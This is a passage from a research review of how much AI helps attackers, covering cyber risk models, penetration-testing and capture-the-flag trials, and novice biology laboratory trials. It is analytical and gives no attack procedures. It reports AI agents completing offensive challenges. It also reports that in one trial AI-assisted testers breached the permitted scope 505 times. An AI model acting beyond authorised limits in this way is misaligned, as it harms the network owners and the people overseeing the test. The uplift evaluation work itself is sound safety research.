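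The wide range came mostly from a disagreement between the workshop's two discussion groups. One group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from a system that could solve hard problems. The other thought that solving capture-the-flag tasks would help only a little, because they are isolated puzzles and real malware development involves many connected problems at once. Better scores on the same kind of test would not settle the disagreement, because it was about how much solving separate problems helps with the whole job.

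For the full risk models, Murray and colleagues used a longer version of this procedure, called a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They considered a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. Each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, covering ten factors that AI might change at five levels of AI ability. The process took weeks or months.

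Repeating this for eight more scenarios would have been too expensive. The researchers instead had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of cybersecurity expert, such as a malware specialist and a threat analyst, and asked a human expert to check the results. On the ransomware scenario, the one they could compare, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attempts, were up to 70% lower. When the researchers combined all the factors, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' estimates was sometimes more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

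With the AI systems available in late 2025, modeled risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues partly attribute the decreases in the other two to how the simulated experts set their ranges, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also report that the number of attempts per actor was never the largest source of change. This finding calls for some caution because attackers could naturally use saved time to make more attempts, and the number of attempts is one of the quantities that the simulated experts estimated much lower than people did.

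### What system cards add

Applying the risk models to a particular AI system requires knowing which benchmark tasks it can solve. Developers publish some of these results in system cards, the reports that accompany new AI models. According to Murray and colleagues, the cards often give only an overall score or a few averages. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 divides the Cybench tasks into three groups by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. The model solved about 99% of those that took under 21 minutes, 50% of those that took 21 to 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones.

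This grouping gives a little information about time, since it shows that the model could reliably take over tasks that took a very fast team up to 21 minutes. Murray and colleagues use solving time to measure difficulty, but note that some tasks take long because they are tedious rather than hard. These tasks add noise to a measure of skill, but they are the ones to look for when measuring saved effort, and a developer could report them separately without running new tests.

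Converting a system's results into a single level of ability loses more information. The models' second benchmark, BountyBench, consists of real software flaws. The researchers ranked its 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best system they knew of had solved five, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added up these positions to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose positions add up to no more than 113. That run is the first fourteen tasks, whose positions add up to 105. The researchers therefore used the experts' estimates for "a system that can solve everything up to task 14" for a system that had solved only two of those fourteen tasks and three much harder ones.

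Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect, and experts could not finish their work without some simplification. But the two systems could save an attacker very different amounts of time. Demirer and colleagues found that the value of automating several steps in ordinary work depends on which steps they are and whether they are adjacent.

### Why each factor gets credit only for its own gain

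Murray and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to find how much each of the four factors contributed to the increase in risk. The calculation starts from the situation without AI and switches the factors to their values with AI one at a time, measuring how much each switch adds. Because the order can affect these amounts, the calculation is repeated for every possible order and the results are averaged.

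In these models the order turns out not to matter. The researchers work with the logarithm of the risk, which turns the product into a sum:

ln(risk) = ln(actors) + ln(attempts) + ln(chance of success) + ln(damage)

Switching one factor from its value without AI, *B*, to its value with AI, *U*, changes only that factor's term in the sum. The sum changes by ln(U) − ln(B) = ln(U/B), whatever values the other factors have. Each factor's credit is therefore the logarithm of its own gain, U/B.

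Suppose AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.5, the number of attempts by 2 and the chance of success by 1.2, and leaves the damage unchanged. Total risk becomes 3.6 times as high. Dividing the increase in proportion to the factors' logarithms (0.41, 0.69 and 0.18) attributes 32% to actors, 54% to attempts and 14% to the chance of success. The same method works for the separate steps within the chance of success.

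In the four-stage attack, the AI system takes over one stage at a quality of 0.5, the same as before, and the attacker uses the freed time to raise the other three from 0.5 to 0.667. The same method gives the AI system's stage a credit of ln(1), which is zero, and gives the other three 0.29 each, which together account for the whole 2.37-fold gain. The total is correct, but all the credit goes to stages where the AI system does nothing. A company that used these figures to decide which abilities to restrict would overlook the one that freed the attacker's time.

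A model with a shared budget of hours would behave differently, because the order in which factors are added would matter. Suppose the factors are "the machine does stage one" and "the machine does stage two", each at a quality of 0.5. Whichever is added first multiplies the chance of success by 2.37, and the second multiplies it by only another 1.69. The Shapley method averages over the two orders and gives each stage a credit of 0.69 on a natural log scale, although neither stage improved in quality.

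SaferAI's models lack a time budget that connects the stages. Multiplication isn't the problem, since the economists' models multiply the stages too. The product will include the gain from having more time for later steps only if the experts think of it and enter higher chances of success for those steps.

### Do the experts already count saved effort?

The experts' estimates may already account for how attackers reallocate freed effort, because the experts estimate each step knowing that the attackers have the AI system throughout the attack. An expert who pictures a real group at work could easily assume that it has more time for the later steps.

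Murray and colleagues' instructions to experts don't mention time saved at other steps, though. To estimate probabilities, experts are asked to consider what else the AI system can probably do, which of these abilities would help against the defences at the step in question, and which defences would still hold. To estimate the number of attempts, they have to consider whether AI lets attackers work on a larger scale. Only the instructions for estimating damage mention the cumulative effect of AI over the whole attack.

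The nine experts did bring up saved time when they discussed the ransomware scenario, but in the summary published by Murray and colleagues it appears mainly under the number of attempts. Some experts argued that AI could greatly shorten the most time-consuming technical work and so allow more attacks. Others doubted that groups would want to attack much more often, because doing so would attract attention. If they are right, attackers could spend the saved hours on making each attack more likely to work. In the model, however, doubts about the number of attempts do not raise the chance of success.

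The pilot study gives the most direct evidence. Participants in the workshop asked how long the criminal group had to complete the step, which the question hadn't specified. Murray and colleagues concluded that future scenarios should be more explicit about such details. Two experts also mentioned time when explaining their answers about the easiest task. One wrote that the system would bring "a small gain on the attack preparation duration" but wouldn't add to the attackers' skills. The other expected it to speed up some minor tasks without affecting success much. Both gave a final estimate of 28%, three percentage points above the starting figure of 25%.

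These two experts noticed the saved time and gave it little value. They may have been right, since an easy task that the fastest team finished in seven minutes doesn't free much time. Their question also covered only a single step, so they had no reason to consider how the group could use the time elsewhere. Two comments are too few to show how experts generally treat saved time, but they do show that an expert can notice a saving without raising their estimate.

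Experts could also make the opposite mistake and count the saved hours more than once. Suppose an expert answers separate questions about the three remaining stages of the four-stage attack, and each time assumes that all ten saved hours go to that stage. Each of the three then gets 20 hours and a quality of 1, although the attacker has only ten saved hours to divide among them.

| How the expert treats the ten saved hours | Quality of each remaining stage | Chance that the attack succeeds | Gain |
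|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.50 | 0.0625 | none |
| Divides them among the three stages | 0.67 | 0.148 | 2.37 times |
| Counts them in full at every stage | 1.00 | 0.5 | 8 times |

All three sets of answers fit a multiplicative model equally well. Estimates collected one step at a time can therefore understate or overstate the danger, and a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell which. Comments in the pilot study weakly suggest that ignoring the hours is the more likely mistake.

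Murray and colleagues list part of this problem among their models' limitations. The models treat each tactic as either a success or a failure, but real attackers can do a step well or badly. An intruder might get into a network but leave traces that make the next steps harder. The models miss such effects because the chance of success at the next step depends only on whether the attacker passed the previous one. They also don't distinguish an attacker who reaches a step early from one who reaches it late.

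Some of these gaps are deliberate. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues advise against steps that introduce dependencies, because dependencies make a model hard to estimate. Modelers could in principle add time to the model, for example by asking the experts about three different amounts of available time. But doing this for every factor would turn each expert's 50 estimates into 150, in a study that already took weeks or months for one scenario.

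Risk modellers know that this difficulty is general. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts, and one of its co-authors is also the lead author on SaferAI's papers. It says that most current models assume the factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. It also notes that the number of possible connections grows quickly: five factors form ten pairs, and ten factors form 45. A model with all fourteen tactics would have 91 pairs. A shared time budget is simpler than 91 unrelated connections because one quantity links all the steps, but modellers still have to find out how attackers divide it.

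### The missing evidence on attackers' behaviour

A broader objection is that these evaluations pay too little attention to what attackers actually do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, point out that risk assessment normally has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. A test of a model's abilities covers the first part and some of the second, but leaves out whether attackers would adopt the tool and how much harm they could do with it. Both researchers took part in SaferAI's pilot study, and Swanda co-wrote the report on the nine risk models, which are meant to fill some of these gaps.

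Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic requests for help with individual steps of an attack. Three leading models of the time complied with at least 90% of them and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, because this kind of help made known techniques somewhat quicker without letting novices carry out complete attacks. But even a modest gain in speed could matter, depending on how much time an already skilled attacker saves and where that time goes, which their test didn't measure.

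Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing emails by the end of 2022, and researchers studied this ability intensively. Yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that tracks such attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing emails was probably not the bottleneck, though they allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the new tools.

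If phishers depended on cheap domains from a service that then closed, time saved on writing would have been of little use to them, because more work wouldn't reopen the service. This suggests that saved effort doesn't always help attackers much, since some stages are fixed and extra effort can't change them.

However, the figures count attacks, so an attacker who used the time to prepare each one more carefully would not have added to the count. They also date from the first two years after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do far less of the work. Telling the explanations apart would require data on how the attackers' working hours changed and how often their emails succeeded.

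Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend that evaluators measure costs as well as accuracy, and compare AI with the tools attackers already use. They cite an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that on tasks both AI and people could complete, AI cost about a thirtieth as much as human labour. A score based only on task completion would not measure that saving.

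## Trials of penetration testers with and without AI

Risk modellers have to assume how attackers would spend the time they save, but researchers can observe how people spend it in a trial. The most informative trial so far involved penetration testers, who attack a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

### Early trials found little time to save

Researchers began making such comparisons in June 2023, when participants in an experiment for DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) played cyber war games using either ChatGPT or search engines. Meta ran a trial before releasing its Llama 3 405B model in 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees spent an hour on a hacking exercise without a language model, then an hour on a similar exercise with Llama's help. Half were experts in offensive security and half had other technical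 backgrounds.

The novices completed 22% more phases of the exercise with the model and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model and saved less than two minutes per phase. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished either exercise.

The trial had much of what a study of reallocation needs, since participants had one hour to divide among several phases and the researchers timed each phase. But everyone did the unassisted exercise first, so practice could explain any gain. Wan and colleagues also note that the phases novices may have finished faster with AI would not have taken them much longer without it, so there was little saved time to move to other phases.

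*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people, half of them with AI, attempted challenges that included three complete attack chains. AI's effects on whether participants finished a whole chain were mostly insignificant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and by 5 for participants with more technical skill.

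AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think that early help gave novices basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. If so, help at one stage would also improve later ones, but through skill and persistence rather than saved hours. Tests of each stage in isolation would miss this effect too.

AI may also have saved participants time. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though neither difference was significant. Because these figures cover only people who finished, they understate the saving if AI helped some weaker participants to finish slowly. Refusals reduced the saving. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times.

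The result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND team gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real security knowledge. To observe how attackers reallocate effort, researchers need a target that still requires work from both people and AI.

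### What testers hand over to AI

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found such a target. They also surveyed 167 people with penetration testing experience (median three years) about how they use AI. About 95% had used it for testing in the past year, mostly through agents that can run commands themselves.

Far more testers used AI than trusted it to work with little or no checking. For analysing weaknesses and choosing a direction of attack, 93% used it in more than a quarter of cases, but only 44% thought it could be trusted to this degree. For post-exploitation (using the access gained to take control of more of the network), the figures were 82% and 38%. Among those who used AI, 87% said they still had to intervene in its work, and 75% checked its output substantially before building on it. This supervision takes up part of the time AI saves.

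Even if AI could do all the technical work, 85% of respondents would keep people involved. Their most common reason was to control risk and keep the test within safe limits. Many criminals would care less about this, so they might delegate more to AI than these testers do. Nearly all responses came from internet addresses in mainland China, and respondents volunteered through security communities, so testers elsewhere may work differently.

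### Forty testers and one network

Yu and colleagues recruited 40 testers and matched them in 20 pairs, mainly by experience. They randomly chose one tester in each pair who could use Claude Code running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model, while the other had to work without any language model. Each tester had eight hours to attack an identical copy of a simulated company network and could divide the time freely. The network had an internet-facing outer zone and three internal networks that testers could reach only by first breaking into the outer zone. The researchers also had the same AI configuration attack the network once by itself.

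Experts then checked the reported findings against the evidence. They scored each accepted finding from one point, for information with no demonstrated impact, to eight points, for complete control of a target or its main function.

| | Testers without AI | Testers with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |

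In 18 of the 20 pairs, the tester with AI had both a higher score and more findings, and both differences were significant. Most of the gap in mean scores (78%) came from findings in the two most serious grades. However, the highest individual score was 158, by a tester without AI, while the best tester with AI scored 135.

The difference in the share of testers who reached the internal network is unlikely to be due to chance. Yu and colleagues give no significance test for it, but an exact McNemar test (the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes) on their counts gives a p-value between 0.002 and 0.021, depending on how the 16 successful testers were spread across the pairs.

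### Counting findings or measuring depth

The AI system working alone scored higher and reported more findings than the average tester who had its help, but it didn't reach the internal network, as 13 of the 20 assisted testers did. An evaluator who looked only at scores and numbers of findings could wrongly conclude that people add nothing to the system, and that testing it alone shows the most harm anyone could do with it.

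The two measures disagree because each weakness found in the outer zone raises the count, even if it gives no further access. An attacker whose goal is further inside gains no more from 22 weaknesses that don't lead there than from one. Averaging stage scores has the same fault, since a higher score at one stage raises the average whether or not it helps the attacker reach the goal.

The stage that decided the outcome is easy to identify here. Yu and colleagues counted the separate targets on which each tester found something:

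| Mean number of targets | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who stayed in the outer zone | 1.59 | 1.86 |
| Testers who reached the internal network | 8.00 | 7.77 |
| All testers | 2.55 | 5.70 |

Within each of the first two rows, AI made almost no difference. The overall gap arose because getting inside was the bottleneck, and testers with AI were much more likely to do it. If 65% of the unassisted testers had got inside, with the same averages, their overall mean would have been 5.76. The figure of 8.00 rests on only three people, who may have been unusually skilled.

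The comparison with the autonomous run is much weaker than the comparison between the two groups of people, because it rests on a single run. Even if the AI system could reach the internal network by itself in 65% of attempts, as often as the assisted testers did, a single run would still fail about one time in three. Further runs would show whether the system needed a person's help.

### Where people intervened

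All 20 assisted testers began by giving the AI system the whole job. In the testers' logs, Yu and colleagues found 1,131 points at which a person then intervened, with a median of 44 per tester. The largest share, 30.6%, came during post-exploitation. Information gathering accounted for 20.5% and reporting for 18.5%.

This is the pattern one would expect if testers left the early work to AI and focused on getting deeper into the network, but the number of interventions doesn't measure how much time they spent. Typing "yes" to a proposed command counts as one intervention, and so does an instruction that took half an hour of thought. Testers who got inside also had more post-exploitation work to intervene in. There is no comparable figure for the unassisted testers, because they had no AI system to interrupt. They may have spent as large a share of their time on this stage, or larger.

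Nearly half of all interventions told the AI system what to do next, and some of these instructions changed the outcome. One tester moved the system off a stalled target, and it then got into the internal network from another. The autonomous run kept exploring the stalled target and ended with 22 findings, none of them in the internal network. When the system reported to a second tester that it had run out of options, the tester asked for a broader search, which also led into the internal network. A third tester accepted a similar report and stopped.

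In these cases the testers reallocated the AI system's time, not their own. Doing this takes a person a few minutes and the judgement to see that a line of attack is failing, so it doesn't depend on having hours freed up. Joint problem-solving of this kind could explain much of the gap between the groups even if no tester moved effort from one stage to another.

Testers who intervened more often tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Two testers used about the same amount of AI computation, but one intervened 14 times and scored 12, while the other intervened 83 times and scored 135. Success probably explains part of this correlation, since a tester whose attack is going well has more to decide. Another tester scored 126 with only 27 interventions, but used about three times as much computation as the tester who scored 135.

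### Did the testers move their effort?

Yu and colleagues suggest that AI may shift human effort toward selecting and advancing attack paths, because it produces more leads and proposed actions for people to choose among. Their study didn't compare the hours that the two groups spent on each stage, so reallocation is an inference from who got inside and where people intervened. But they recorded the screens of all 40 testers, so it may still be possible to work out the hours.

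The result could also depend heavily on this one network. Of the 13 assisted testers who got inside, 12 used the same entry point. Without it, the gap between the groups might have been much smaller. Two of the three unassisted testers who got inside used a method that didn't work for any assisted tester. The unassisted group also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, 11 of them in the two most serious grades.

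Yu and colleagues chose their AI configuration partly because it would do authorised security work without frequent refusals. A stronger system might have reached the internal network on its own, and the study would then have provided less evidence about the value of human effort.

Half of the unassisted testers made two findings or fewer in eight hours. If nearly all testers now use AI, people who have to work without it for a day may do worse than testers who never had it. The comparison measures the effect of taking AI away from people who may be used to it, which could overstate what they gained from using it.

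Testers also have duties that attackers don't. They write reports, and with AI they had more to report. The assisted group submitted 411 candidate findings, compared with 139 from the other group. Experts rejected about a quarter of the assisted group's candidates and, by the published figures, about a fifth of the other group's. Testers must also stay within the limits the network's owner sets, and about a fifth of all interventions restricted or stopped what the AI system was doing. An attacker could spend most of that effort on the attack.

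Despite this supervision, 15 of the 20 assisted testers went outside the permitted area at least once, compared with two of the unassisted testers. Four people accounted for 87% of the assisted group's 505 violations. Such violations aren't inevitable, since *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reported none by any participant in a study on a real university network with trained monitors.

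### A study that timed the work

The closest thing to a direct observation of reallocated effort comes from reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) gave 24 experts and 24 novices two programs to analyse, with AI features switched on for one, chosen at random. The software recorded how long each person spent looking at each function, a small unit of a program.

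Experts spent significantly different amounts of time on six functions with AI than without it. With AI, they got through four of these, which contained standard algorithms with public documentation, more than twice as fast. They took at least three times as long on the other two, which were custom code written for the exercise. A novice described the same shift, saying that AI saved time on the standard parts and left more for the "more interesting parts to reverse engineer".

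The experts didn't benefit from AI overall. Basque and colleagues divided each person's score for understanding the program by the minutes taken, and this rate hardly changed when experts used AI. Novices nearly doubled their rate with AI and matched the experts.

The experts may not have moved the time to the custom code on purpose. The AI models of 2024 and 2025 were weaker on unfamiliar code and sometimes misled people. After the AI suggested a security flaw that didn't exist, three participants reported it, and they spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions concerned. Spending longer on a difficult stage can be a sign of confusion as well as of care, and evaluators can't distinguish the two from timing alone.

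The scoring may also have hidden an improvement. Participants earned one point for each of seven facts about a program, and an eighth for a fully correct solution. Two or three of the seven points, depending on the program, were for recognising standard algorithms. An expert who understood the custom code more thoroughly could gain few extra points. Like the count of findings in the trial by Yu and colleagues, this score is a sum of separate results.

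AI can now do this exercise without a person. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the same two programs to nine models, and three scored within one point of the best human analysts or higher. The strongest models read widely through the code and rarely reread any of it, whereas people return to the same functions repeatedly. The models' approach needs a lot of memory, and in some groups of real programs, up to 39% were too large for even a very large model memory to hold at once. People may therefore keep a role in analysing those programs for longer.

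### Contests and the cost of passing messages

Whether AI frees people's time depends partly on how they use it. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants who had access to an AI assistant during a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest. Most had expected to work with it by trial and error, but they most often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution.

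Participants who handed the thinking over to the assistant spent much of their time passing messages between it and the computer. When the assistant suggested a command, they typically ran it and sent back the output within 23 seconds, and they almost never rejected a suggestion. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these participants were acting as an interface between the assistant and the computer. Someone who does this all day has no time left for a harder stage. Agents that run their own commands, like the one in the penetration testing trial, remove this chore. Trials that gave people only a chatbot may therefore have found little reallocation because users were busy relaying commands and output.

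Tang and colleagues also ran 12 autonomous set-ups on the same challenges. The best would have come second among the human teams, after running for about four hours and costing under $100. They conclude that the main limit on the assisted teams was often the people, who wrote poor prompts and left out context. But in the trial by Yu and colleagues, people seemed to help the AI system get further. The tasks may explain the difference. Contest challenges are separate puzzles whose points add up, so a system can do well without deciding which of its results is worth building on. The contest also had no comparison group without AI, so it can't show how much the assistant helped.

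The studies differ on who gains most from AI. Novices gained more than experienced people in the reverse engineering study and, less clearly, in RAND's trial. A larger contest on the training platform Hack The Box suggests the opposite. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the organisers compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams over 72 hours, and that the AI teams completed significantly more of their challenges. But IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that experienced teams got the benefit and less-skilled teams did worse with AI.

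The contest result fits the idea that saved time is worth most to people who can already do the remaining work. But it is weak evidence, because the contest did not randomly assign teams to use AI, and the less-skilled teams that entered with agents may have differed from those without them. The penetration testing trial did use random assignment, and its researchers had sorted the testers into four levels of experience. But it had only one pair at the lowest level and three at the highest, which was too few to settle the question.

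## Trials of novices doing biology with and without AI

The penetration testers were already skilled and worked entirely on computers. Biology researchers, by contrast, have studied beginners, including in a real laboratory. The largest of these trials is the best published evidence that AI can help people with parts of a job without helping them finish it.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

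Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They got a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The five tasks were harmless versions of skills that someone could misuse. Three formed a core set, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three.

| Task | Completed without AI | Completed with AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
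|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary task | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| First core task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Second core task | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Third core task | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Final task | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Only nine people completed the core set, four with AI and five without. The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference on the first core task came closest to significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI completed that task, compared with 62.5% of those without, and this difference was statistically significant.

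Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of those steps, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the group without AI. This count overstates the evidence because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to persist through the task. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

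### A higher average, but no more finishers

The average completion rate across the three core tasks was 28.5% without AI and 34.2% with it, a gain of nearly six percentage points. But slightly fewer people in the AI group finished all three tasks, so in this case the stage scores would overstate AI's help.

Multiplying the rates doesn't work either. Participants had to succeed at the first core task before attempting the third, so the third task's rate already includes the first. Multiplying it by the second task's rate gives a predicted completion rate for the whole set of 2.2% without AI and 2.8% with it. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, because the same few people tended to succeed at both hard tasks. Five of the nine people who completed the third task without AI completed the whole set, compared with four of the 14 who completed it with AI.

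AI may therefore have helped more people complete one hard task without helping the same person complete both. But so few people finished both that this could easily be chance, since two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

### Much larger gains on paper

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no science background and answered written questions, alternately with and without AI. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and most did one longer task, either with or without AI. On average, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

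Novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. But the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a similar gain in writing protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this is a ratio of odds, the success rate rose by a smaller factor. If 20% could do it without AI, for example, 54% could do it with AI, which is 2.7 times as many.

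These studies are hard to compare because they test different kinds of people and define success differently. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* and propose common criteria. They cite an earlier RAND experiment in which 15 teams wrote plans for a biological attack and the language models of summer 2023 made no significant difference. In their own trial at Amazon, people with basic scientific training wrote attack plans in four areas, and experts rated each plan both in parts and as a whole. The researchers confirmed a significant and sizeable gain in only one area, which was not biology.

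| Study | Participants | What they had to produce | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Physical results on three core tasks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Written answers and code | 4.16 times as accurate |
| UK AI Security Institute | Non-experts | A written protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one |
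| Gupta and colleagues | People with basic scientific training | Written plans in four areas | Confirmed gain in one area |

The gap between written and physical work exists partly because a novice can hand in a model's answer without understanding it. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so much of the measured gain probably comes from what the models could do by themselves. In a laboratory, somebody has to follow the advice, notice when it is wrong and ask a useful follow-up question. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

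Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Why so few people finished

Some laboratory stages may be fixed, and these would limit overall success however much time AI saved elsewhere. A shortage of materials can't be the reason here, since the researchers supplied them. Hands-on skill is a more likely reason, but the results don't show that it is fixed. Hong and colleagues had expected the first core task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. More than half of the participants without AI still completed it. Half had done so by day 45, compared with day 31 for those with AI. People acquired the skill slowly, through practice. Most never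 completed the other two core tasks, and an eight-week trial can't show whether another eight weeks would have helped.

Bad advice from the models also held participants back. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models were frequently wrong and concluded that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only barrier. This fits the results of the second core task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Participants with AI submitted their first request for supplies sooner but were no quicker to submit a correct one.

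The trial was also too small to exclude a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw without AI, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The confidence interval for the whole core set includes the 2.37-fold gain from the four-stage example. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest effect on single tasks is therefore quite possible, though a very large one looks unlikely.

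Newer models may do better. Four frontier models came out during the trial, and the SecureBio and RAND researchers found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol at interpreting data from routine experiments. But that test involved no novices, and the 2025 results give reason not to assume that a model's score will carry over to work in the lab.

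In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records. Before the results came out, their median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. After learning the real figure, they expected only a small rise, to 7% in a repeat with 2026 models and 11% in 2030. These later forecasts deserve some caution, since the same people's first forecast was five times the real figure.

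No newer randomised laboratory trial appears to have settled the question. A review from September 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, still relies on the 2025 trial for its evidence on novices in the laboratory. A post by METR (2026) puts the cost of one such trial at $1.9 million and says that four people had to focus on it for over a year.

The small sample is the most certain of these explanations, and it is enough to make a moderate effect still possible. There is direct evidence that models gave bad advice, and newer models seem to do so less. The fixed-stages explanation has the weakest support, because nobody has tested whether novices would finish the harder tasks if they had more time.

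### Where the saved time went

Participants in the laboratory trial could reallocate effort, because they had one overall budget of hours and could choose which of the available tasks to work on. On the first core task, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. This average counts people who never succeeded as taking the whole period, so it reflects a higher success rate as well as faster work. Some participants must still have had more time left for the harder tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no significant improvement on those tasks.

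This is only weak evidence against a large gain from reallocation among novices, because nobody knows whether they spent the extra days on the harder tasks. The researchers logged computer use and asked participants each day about the tasks they had worked on. They reported the hours participants spent with AI tools and on websites, but not how participants divided their time among the tasks. The daily answers could show that division at least roughly.

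The computer-based studies provide even less evidence of how people reallocate freed effort. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to record their best answer and their confidence at regular intervals. These records can show when AI helps within a task, but not whether participants moved time between tasks. In the Amazon trial, one group wrote plans without AI on the first day and revised them with AI on the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so an improvement on the second day could come from the AI or from the extra day of work.

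Researchers can measure reallocation. In a randomised experiment on AI use in higher education, Reyes found that students with AI spent less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information. None of the biology studies reports a comparable result.

The time AI saves on writing may also be small compared with the length of laboratory work. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a model can write a detailed protocol in seconds, while an expert would need several hours. A novice would save more time than an expert, but a few hours is a small part of the 156 hours each participant had.

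### What a passed test would leave open

The laboratory trial grew out of a wider argument about what such tests can prove. In the blog essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Righetti (2024) pointed out that the tests are informative mainly when an AI system fails, because it is then probably safe. When a system passes, critics can still name barriers that the test left out. For example, a novice who succeeds at laboratory exercises may be unable to do the same work outside a professional laboratory.

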